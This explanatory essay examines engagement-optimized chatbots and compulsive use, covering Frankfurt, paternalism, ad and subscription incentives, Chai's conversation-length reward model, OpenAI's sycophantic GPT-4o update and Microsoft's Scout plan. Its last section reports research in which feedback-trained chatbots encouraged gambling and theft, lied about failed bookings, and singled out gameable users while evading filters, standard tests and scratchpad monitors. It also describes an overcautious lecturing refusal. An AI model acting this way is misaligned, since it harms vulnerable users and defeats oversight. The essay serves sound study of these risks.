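# Engagement-Optimized AI and Compulsive or Self-Destructive Behavior

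## What engagement, compulsion and paternalism mean here

Engagement-optimized AI is software, usually a chatbot, whose developer has chosen or trained its behavior so that people use it more. Engagement is how much and how often they use it, which companies measure by session length, messages sent, return visits or retention (the share of users still using it after a week or a month). Much of what raises engagement is harmless, since a chatbot that answers well gets more visits. Optimizing for engagement becomes a problem when the behavior that keeps a person talking also feeds a habit they are trying to break or supports a plan that will hurt them. A company accused of this can offer the defence from adult choice, which holds that adults may run their own lives, even badly, and that a company does no wrong by giving them what they choose.

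Suppose someone who gambles online wants to stop. Last week they told a chatbot this and asked for help staying away from betting sites. Tonight they have lost £400 at roulette, and at 2 a.m. they ask the same chatbot for a plan to win it back.

The chatbot might refuse to discuss betting, lecture the person about how gambling ruins families, and give them a helpline number. All of this is accurate, but it treats an adult's question as an offence and tells them little they didn't know, and they still have the betting site open in another tab.

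Or the AI might encourage the plan by praising the person's determination, proposing that they double the stake after each loss, and asking them to report back after every spin. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It also increases engagement, because the conversation may now last all night.

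A frank reply would answer the question by explaining that the plan the person wants does not exist. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on red wins on 18 of the 37 numbers, so the player loses on average 1/37 of everything staked, or about £2.70 in every £100. Doubling after each loss produces many small wins and an occasional ruinous loss, but it does not change the average loss per pound staked. The chatbot could then bring up what the person told it last week, ask whether they still want to stop, and offer to help them block betting sites before they go to bed. Such a block is a commitment device, a limit people set in advance on their own later behavior.

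The cheering reply is the failure discussed below, and the lecture is a mistake a nervous developer might make in trying to avoid it. A chatbot can avoid both nannying and indulging its users. The frank reply does this by responding to an aim the person had already stated.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

That last step raises a problem. The person sincerely asked both for help to stop and for a plan to carry on, so why should last week's request count for more?

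The usual tool for this question comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, or to be rid of it. When people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on the paper gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

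Frankfurt's best-known character is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and sides with the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with the wanton, who has the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict, by contrast, is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

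The gambler at 2 a.m. looks like the unwilling addict. Stopping is their endorsed preference, meaning one they stand by on reflection, and they would rather not act on the urge to chase the money. Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, helps explain why they can still give in to that urge at night despite a plan they made during the day.

Frankfurt's distinction has two limits. A desire about a desire is still a desire, and a person may have picked it up from a scolding relative or in a fit of shame. A chatbot also cannot directly observe which desire a person sides with. It has to infer this from what the person has said, whether they said it calmly and more than once, and what the request itself suggests. A request that involves chasing losses, for instance, shows one of the signs psychiatrists use to diagnose gambling disorder. But someone who plays roulette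 with money set aside for it, and who asks the same question out of curiosity, should get the same arithmetic and needs no talk about quitting.

### Heavy use and compulsive use

A person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and is content with that is a heavy user. Use is compulsive when it continues even though it harms the person and they want to cut back. Even forty minutes a night can be compulsive if someone has tried to stop and keeps losing sleep because of it. Company metrics such as session length and return visits don't distinguish compulsive use from heavy use, and may even make the contented user look more worrying.

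Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, measured the amount of chatbot use separately from problematic use. They surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. They asked how often people used the chatbots and how long sessions lasted, and measured problematic use with questions adapted from a scale for problematic internet use. Frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness, and session length was linked to loneliness only indirectly, through problematic use. A single survey cannot show whether loneliness or problematic use came first, and lonely people may be more prone to problematic use. Still, the result is a reason not to infer harm from usage time alone.

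People also use "addicted" loosely in everyday speech. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones. They reserve "dependency" for rare, severe cases that damage health or livelihood, with gambling and substance abuse as the main examples, and describe a milder, more common pattern in which an activity crowds out sleep, exercise or company. Whether the milder pattern is compulsive in the sense above depends on whether the person wants to cut back, and someone has to ask them to find out.

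### Hard and soft paternalism

Someone might call the lecture at 2 a.m. paternalistic. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X acts paternalistically toward Y when X's act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

Under these conditions, the lecture may not count as paternalism. A company that builds in refusals because it fears lawsuits does not meet the last condition, regardless of how the refusal feels to the user. It is also unclear whether a refusal is interference. Dworkin counts threats, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to as clear examples, but is unsure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. A chatbot that declines to write a betting plan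 takes away less than she does, since the user can find one with a search. The refusal is more plausibly interference if the chatbot also won't explain the odds, because it then withholds information the user could use to decide.

Philosophers disagree about when paternalism is acceptable, and mainly about whether it may override a voluntary choice. Hard paternalism allows overriding a person's informed and voluntary choice for that person's own good, while soft paternalism allows intervention only where the choice may not be voluntary, for example because of deception, compulsion or crisis. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge. If a bystander saw the danger but shared no language with the walker, a soft paternalist would hold the walker back just long enough to find out whether they knew about the damage, and would then let them go, even if they meant to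 die. A hard paternalist thinks that one may sometimes continue to hold them back. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, also distinguishes the two by whether the person chose the act "in a substantially voluntary way". The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Dworkin summarizes the position, would let others inform people who are not acting fully voluntarily and point out flaws in their reasoning, but would require everyone to respect whatever voluntary choice follows.

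Compulsion makes it doubtful that the gambler's 2 a.m. request is fully voluntary, so a soft paternalist would have grounds for some interference. The frank reply hardly needs that justification, because it is probably not paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions. Telling people the odds does not limit their liberty, and this person had asked for help with stopping, which comes close to consent. Opposition to paternalism does not justify the cheering reply, since people can be left free to bet without being encouraged to do so.

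Dworkin calls paternalism weak if it corrects only the means people choose, and strong if it may also correct their ends. If the gambler's end is to get the £400 back, a weak paternalist could object that more roulette is a poor means to it, but only a strong paternalist could object to gambling as a way to spend one's life. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* makes a related distinction between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, and judging them by a standard wholly outside it. Holding gamblers to their own wish to stop applies an internal standard, while telling contented gamblers to quit applies an external one.

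If a regulator forbade companies to offer the cheering reply, it would be restricting the companies in order to protect users. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on manufacturing cigarettes. Such a ban still counts as paternalism, Dworkin argues, because the smoker consents to the harm, assuming that the relevant information is available. Because of that condition, a rule against a product that misleads its users looks less like paternalism and more like ordinary protection from other people's conduct.

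### Companions, assistants and how many people use them

A companion product is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Replika, Chai or Character.AI. An assistant product is a general chatbot or agent that a company sells as a tool for tasks, such as ChatGPT. These labels reflect how companies market the products more than how people use them. Among the regular companion users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, only about 12% first came for companionship, while 31% were curious about the technology and 26% wanted entertainment. Some people also use assistant products as companions. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, defined AI companions in a 2025 survey as platforms that serve as "digital friends". According to CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship*, its researchers added that teenagers use ChatGPT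 and Claude in the same way.

General-purpose assistants may well provide most of the companionship and emotional support that adults get from AI. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 people, matched to the UK census, before a four-week trial in which participants grew more attached to the warmer models but enjoyed them less. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. The survey also reports 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily, which could be shares of that group or of the whole sample. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% and purpose-built companions for 5%, presumably as shares of the people who had used AI in this way. The same researchers also put 100 test prompts to 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, which covered humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience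 and signs of personal investment in the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year.

The broadest survey of young people, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* explains that these figures are medians across countries. They are rough because Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. Among daily AI users, 50% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness after adjustment for other factors, though the researchers could not tell whether lonely people were more likely to turn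 to chatbots or chatbot use made people lonelier.

Other surveys give different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults online have significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots, but the uses it lists in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) include amusement. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection, grouped 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 by how they use AI, regardless of the product. According to The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, 39% use it mainly as a practical tool, 18% for personal support and 15% in intimate, companion-like ways, while 28% rarely or never use it. Companionship with AI is common, but none of these percentages measures compulsive use.

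How a chatbot responds when one of these people confides in it depends on how its developer trained it. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then tune it on feedback by collecting judgments of its replies from paid raters, users or other models, and adjusting it to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgments typically concern brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people may use the product for months. A thumbs-up button collects a rating at the time of the exchange, and at 2 a.m. the gambler might well rate the cheering reply above the frank one.

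## How revenue and usage metrics reach a model's training

One user's thumbs-up is one rating among millions, and the company decides how to use them. Its revenue usually affects its chatbot's behavior through a metric. A company that earns more when people come back will track how many do. Its engineers may then train the model on that number, or on something that tends to rise with it, or they may train several versions and release the one that scores best. Either way, users get more of the kinds of replies that scored well. Users can lose sleep as a result even if nobody at the company wants that, because a product manager can aim for more daily users, and an engineer for a higher score, without reading the conversations behind the numbers.

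### What each way of charging rewards

When a chatbot carries ads, a longer conversation can earn more because it has room for more of them. OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views, or six cents per view, when it began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. If a reply costs less than that to produce, the company profits from every further reply that carries an ad. Google has since launched "multiturn ads" in the US, which appear as a user goes back and forth with AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, according to Search Engine Roundtable's October 2026 article *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*.

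But many advertisers care more about what people buy than about how long they look. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 most campaigns on ChatGPT were bidding for clicks or outcomes. Under such bidding, someone who spends five minutes comparing running shoes may be worth more than someone who talks about a divorce for hours. Advertising therefore gives a company a strong reason to attract many people and to be where they go when they are about to spend money, but a weaker reason to prolong any particular conversation.

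A flat subscription changes the arithmetic, because each reply uses computing time and the subscriber pays the same however many they get. Let p be the monthly price, c the cost of answering one message, m the number of messages a subscriber sends in a month, and r the share of subscribers who renew each month. If r stays constant, the average subscriber stays for 1/(1 − r) months, and the company's profit on that person is

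(p − cm) / (1 − r)

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, each message costs the company half a cent to answer, and a subscriber sends 800 messages a month. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the company makes $16 a month for an average of ten months, or $160 per subscriber. Doubling the messages to 1,600 a month lowers that profit to $120. Keeping them at 800 but raising the renewal rate to 95% increases it from $160 to $320. With these invented figures, the company earns more when people stay subscribed longer and send fewer messages.

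OpenAI's terms show that it treats messages as a cost. Free-tier users can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of its notice about testing ads. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul".

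That argument is sound for people who subscribe because the product helps them, but less reassuring for those who subscribe because they can't stop using it. In the example above, doubling the messages loses money if the renewal rate stays at 90%. But if the extra messages come with a nightly habit that pushes renewals above 92.5%, the company makes more profit despite the higher computing bill. A flat fee removes the incentive to increase usage for its own sake, but companies still have a reason to build habits, including compulsive ones.

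When a company sells features through in-app purchases, its income depends on how much someone wants a feature when the price appears. Replika, a companion product, once ran on OpenAI's models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how users reacted when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Attachment matters more than hours of use when companies charge this way, since a person who chats briefly but can't bear to lose the relationship may pay more readily than one who chats all day for fun. This single case can't show how common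 such charges are, or whether Replika foresaw the distress.

### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

Advertising is the newest of these sources of income for chatbots. OpenAI's ads passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch and $1 billion by the end of August. By October, they ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the Free plan and Go, the cheapest subscription, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

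In August, ads still made up only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. The article also cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad. Anthropic has kept ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Google has shown them in AI Mode since May 2025 and seems to be preparing them for its Gemini app, judging by a Google DeepMind job advert that refers to ads based on users' conversations (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*). OpenAI has not ruled out ads in "dots", an assistant that acts without waiting for a request, but it does not currently use information from a person's dot to target ads, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*.

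Before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. During the first tests, it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Benji Shomair, who runs the advertising business, told an industry conference in November 2026 that user trust comes first and value to advertisers last. He also argued that OpenAI's mission requires an ad business because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*.

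Critics expect commercial incentives to prevail eventually. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) treats talk of addictive technology as shorthand for the advertising model behind social media, and describes OpenAI's ad platform as largely modeled on Instagram's. The forecast is based on another industry, and OpenAI's published rules are some evidence against it. However, OpenAI could follow its rule about answers, keeping every advertiser's influence out of ChatGPT's replies, and still tune those replies to bring people back, which would give it more people to show ads to. Its promise about time spent addresses this risk more directly but does not cover return visits.

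### How Chai trained on conversation length

The most complete public account of a company turning engagement into a training signal is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023). It describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers wanted to make these chatbots more engaging so that more users would stay. They used GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, and tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. A company could apply the same method to a current model, since it mainly requires a record of which users kept talking.

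Their main metric was mean conversation length, the average number of turns in a session, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. For a set D of sessions, with |C| standing for the number of turns in session C,

MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every session C in D

If three users have sessions of 4, 6 and 20 turns, the mean length is 10, so one person who stays up late can raise the average well above the length of the other two sessions.

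The next step was to decide which replies had kept people talking. Paying raters to judge each one would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used what the user did next. In a conversation of N turns, they gave reply number i a label y as follows:

y = 1 ("engaging") if i ≤ N − K

y = 0 ("not engaging") if i > N − K

A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, where K is a number the researchers choose. The last K replies before the user leaves therefore all count as failures. The formula in the paper gives one reply both labels, evidently by mistake, so the definition here follows the paper's description in words. The researchers tried K at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best.

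They then trained a reward model, a second and much smaller model that reads the conversation so far and a possible next reply, and estimates the probability that this reply would earn a 1:

R(reply) = P(y = 1 | the reply and the conversation before it)

To use the reward model, they had the chatbot draft several replies to each message, usually four, and sent the user the one that scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. They described it as a step toward reinforcement learning, which would retrain the chatbot to write high-scoring replies.

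Suppose the gambler's 2 a.m. conversation took place on such a system and lasted six turns. In the first four, the gambler describes the night's losses and the chatbot explains the odds. In its fifth reply, the chatbot explains how to block betting sites and suggests stopping for the night. The gambler says the block is on and says goodnight, and the chatbot's sixth reply wishes them a good night's sleep. With N = 6 and K = 2, replies one to four get a 1, and replies five and six get a 0. The fifth reply helped the gambler most, but the training data labels it a failure. If the chatbot had instead asked which number the ball landed on last, and the gambler had stayed for two more messages, the fifth reply would have earned a 1.

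One mislabeled reply would do little damage. People leave conversations for many reasons, such as a flat battery or a ringing doorbell, and over millions of conversations these affect good and bad replies alike. But a reply that helps someone leave, such as a goodnight, nearly always comes just before they leave, so a reward model trained on enough data should learn to score such replies lower. When a user then mentions being tired, all four drafts may score low, but the system will still send the one most likely to get another message. Irvine and colleagues did not report how their chatbots handled goodbyes, so this is an inference from the labeling rule.

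The method did what the company wanted. In A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results, the authors report conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. They also ran a thirty-day test that compared three ways of labeling replies, each against the same chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
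|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise remain after a month, a 30.3% rise means about 13 would. The margins of error on retention are about ±4.5 percentage points.

The first two rows bear on the argument about subscriptions. In this test, choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention the next month about twice as much as choosing replies that kept users talking. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have had little reason to use the "keeps talking" label alone. It would still have had some reason to combine the two labels, because that gave the best retention. Under the combined label, the goodnight reply still counts as a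 failure.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. Training reward models on these ratings lengthened conversations much less than training them on users' behavior. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

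Drafting 16 replies instead of 4 made conversations almost 14% longer, but the company stayed with 4 because of the cost. Doubling the number of drafts doubled the computing bill, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Chai's researchers were testing their own product, and their paper still has unfilled placeholders for some figures, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They wrote explicitly that they were optimizing for engagement. They assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves more, but did not ask users whether they were glad of the extra time.

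### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published much less about how it trains its models, but one failure led it to explain part of the process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

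A new signal can do this even if the old one stays in place. Suppose the frank reply to the gambler scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while the cheering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups carry 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If they carry half the weight, the cheering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips once the weight passes 37.5%. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published how it weights its signals, but any two signals that rank frank and flattering replies in opposite orders will have a crossover. Experiments have since studied in detail how training on users' approval affects a model.

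Return visits were measured at a later stage, in A/B tests. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important metric. Engineers built many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it the next day.

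The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and felt that it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too much. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it began a full rollback the next day.

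The two accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that, before the release, the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. It said it had launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and called that the wrong decision.

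OpenAI trained on users' approval, and it released a version that did well on approval and daily return visits despite its own specialists' doubts. No one has shown that it used return visits as a reward signal in training, but they helped decide which finished version people got. This resembles Chai's best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of single replies. A company that keeps releasing whichever candidate people come back to will drift toward models that bring people back, even if it never trains on that metric. There is also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, and the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

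In the rollback, OpenAI restored a version of ChatGPT from late March known as GG. That version was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described as too sycophantic. Some of the people who came to harm while using ChatGPT in 2025 were talking to it in the months after the rollback.

### Time spent and return visits

In an August 2025 statement about its goals, OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and that it had changed how it uses feedback since the spring. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

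Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. OpenAI ranks urgent problems as yellow, orange or red, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times that Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman moved to "code red", told staff to work on personalization, speed and reliability, and temporarily paused the advertising project.

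The memo is consistent with the August statement, since OpenAI had already acknowledged tracking daily returns. A target for daily users doesn't reward long sessions, because someone who asks one question adds as much to the count as someone who sends 500 messages. The problem is treating a return as proof of usefulness. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT each evening and a gambler who asks it each night how to win back losses each add one to the daily total. OpenAI said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, which would be needed to distinguish these cases.

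Whether the target changed how ChatGPT behaves can only be inferred. In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again, and the company gave users a choice of personalities. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present this as an attempt to win users back. The timing fits, but many users had also complained that the safer model was cold, and OpenAI might have responded to those complaints even without a target for daily use.

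### Microsoft's plan for Scout

In June 2026, a leaked Microsoft plan for Scout, an assistant that carries out office tasks such as sending emails and editing calendars, drew much attention because companies rarely write down a wish to make people dependent. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reported that the first phase of the internal three-phase launch plan was headed "Make people addicted". Under that heading, the plan called for expanding the user base and building tools that would make people "depend on it daily", and stated that this was already happening.

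Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disowned the plan in a message to about 50 senior engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan*. He called addiction "absolutely a non goal", said he did not know what the document was, and suggested that whoever was writing and leaking such nonsense might want to work elsewhere. Microsoft told the press that it wanted to give people time back rather than increase their screen time, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026).

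The document was harder to dismiss than Nadella suggested. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that the document listed two executives as its authors, including Omar Shahine, the corporate vice president in charge of Scout. An AI tool helped write it, but a note in the text said a human had verified every sentence.

The plan's wording is known, but what its authors meant by "addictive" is less certain. People in the software business often call a product addictive when they mean that customers like it, and someone can depend on a calendar assistant every day while spending less time at a screen. Microsoft also has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, as Battelle observes, so it has less to gain than its rivals from holding people's attention. But the authors used the word in a heading and again in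 a summary of the plan, where they promised to go from "addictive app to agentic platform". Nadella's message establishes the company's official position but doesn't show how the Scout team had been judging its own work. The numbers the team tracked, and any use it made of them in training or in choosing between versions, would be better evidence of intent than the heading, but the published reports do not include them.

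## What training on user approval teaches a model

Companies rarely publish how training on usage or user approval changed a model, so some of the clearest evidence comes from researchers who ran such training themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to encourage drug use, gambling and theft. When only 2% of the users rewarded this encouragement, a chatbot learned to give it to those users and treat the rest well.

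### Training on simulated ratings

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with an invented person and a request. Another copy of Llama played that person and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, except in one setting where the researchers found Llama unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. Training then repeated four steps:

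1. The chatbot talks with a new sample of simulated users, who rate its replies.
2. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that replies like those in the first group become more likely and replies like those in the second become less likely.
4. The adjusted chatbot starts the next round.

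The third step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from a rating of a single reply, the kind a thumbs-up button collects. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message. Nobody told the chatbot to encourage harm, but its replies vary by chance, and some encourage it slightly more than others. If those replies get better ratings, the next round starts with a chatbot that is slightly more encouraging.

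The researchers did this in four settings:

| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a strong urge, such as to drink, gamble or steal | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim that the booking went through, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
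| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

One invented user in the therapy setting is a pharmacist who spends much of her salary on scratch cards and lottery tickets. She is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for her gambling. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan, and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. Replies like this appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. The same training also made Google's Gemma 2 models much more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion.

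In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, where users can't see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would thank a chatbot for talking them out of a relapse. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful replies.

### Why 2% of users is enough

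A gameable user is someone from whom a chatbot can get positive feedback by harmful means, such as approving of a relapse. In the mixed runs, gameable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while other users' profiles suggested that they made their own decisions. The two groups' simulated ratings differed accordingly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

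A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a gameable user gives validation a score of 1 and an honest reply a score of 0, and that every other user does the opposite. With 2% of users gameable, the average scores are:

Honest replies to everyone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

Validation for everyone: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

Validation for gameable users only: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

The targeted policy scores best, so training that keeps raising the score will tend toward it. A developer would see average satisfaction rise from 0.98 to 1.00 and might take this for a small improvement. Reading conversations at random would help only somewhat, because a reviewer who read 100 of them would still have a 13% chance of finding no harmful reply.

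To follow this policy, the chatbot needs some clue about which users are gameable. Suppose that a share q of the users who show a certain clue are gameable. Validating all of them scores q on average, and being honest with all of them scores 1 − q, so validation scores higher only if q is above one half. If 2% of all users are gameable, q is above one half only when the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else. Profiles that nearly state that a user is gullible can meet that condition, but much of what a real person types would not.

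Williams and colleagues tested other clues to which users were gameable, in populations where half were. In one version, the profiles differed only in the person's favorite color, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm in people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the later conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

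These tests show that the clue can be arbitrary, but not that a faint clue would be enough at 2%, because any clue raises q above one half in an evenly split population. A product that remembers its users has far more evidence about them than one opening message provides. The memory that lets a chatbot remind the gambler about wanting to stop last week could also contain evidence that this person rewards the cheering reply.

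### Why safety data, filters and standard tests fell short

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four methods worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead,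 for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never notice this kind of persuasion, though they would soon have discovered that a booking had failed.

The filter's failure is more surprising in the therapy and political settings, where the judge model identified and removed most of the harmful replies. The chatbot still learned to produce such replies by training on borderline conversations that passed the filter. Removing the worst examples is not enough if the remaining ones still reward milder forms of the same behavior.

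Standard tests missed much of the problem too. On two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. These tests use the same general questions for every model and don't include the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Chatbots also trained on safety data sometimes scored better than the original while remaining harmful in therapy conversations. To catch the behavior, an evaluator would need conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

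The researchers also let a trained chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's well-being, even in situations designed to make that difficult. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Written reasoning may not match the computation that produces a reply, so it can't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But a monitor that searched the scratchpad for malice would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

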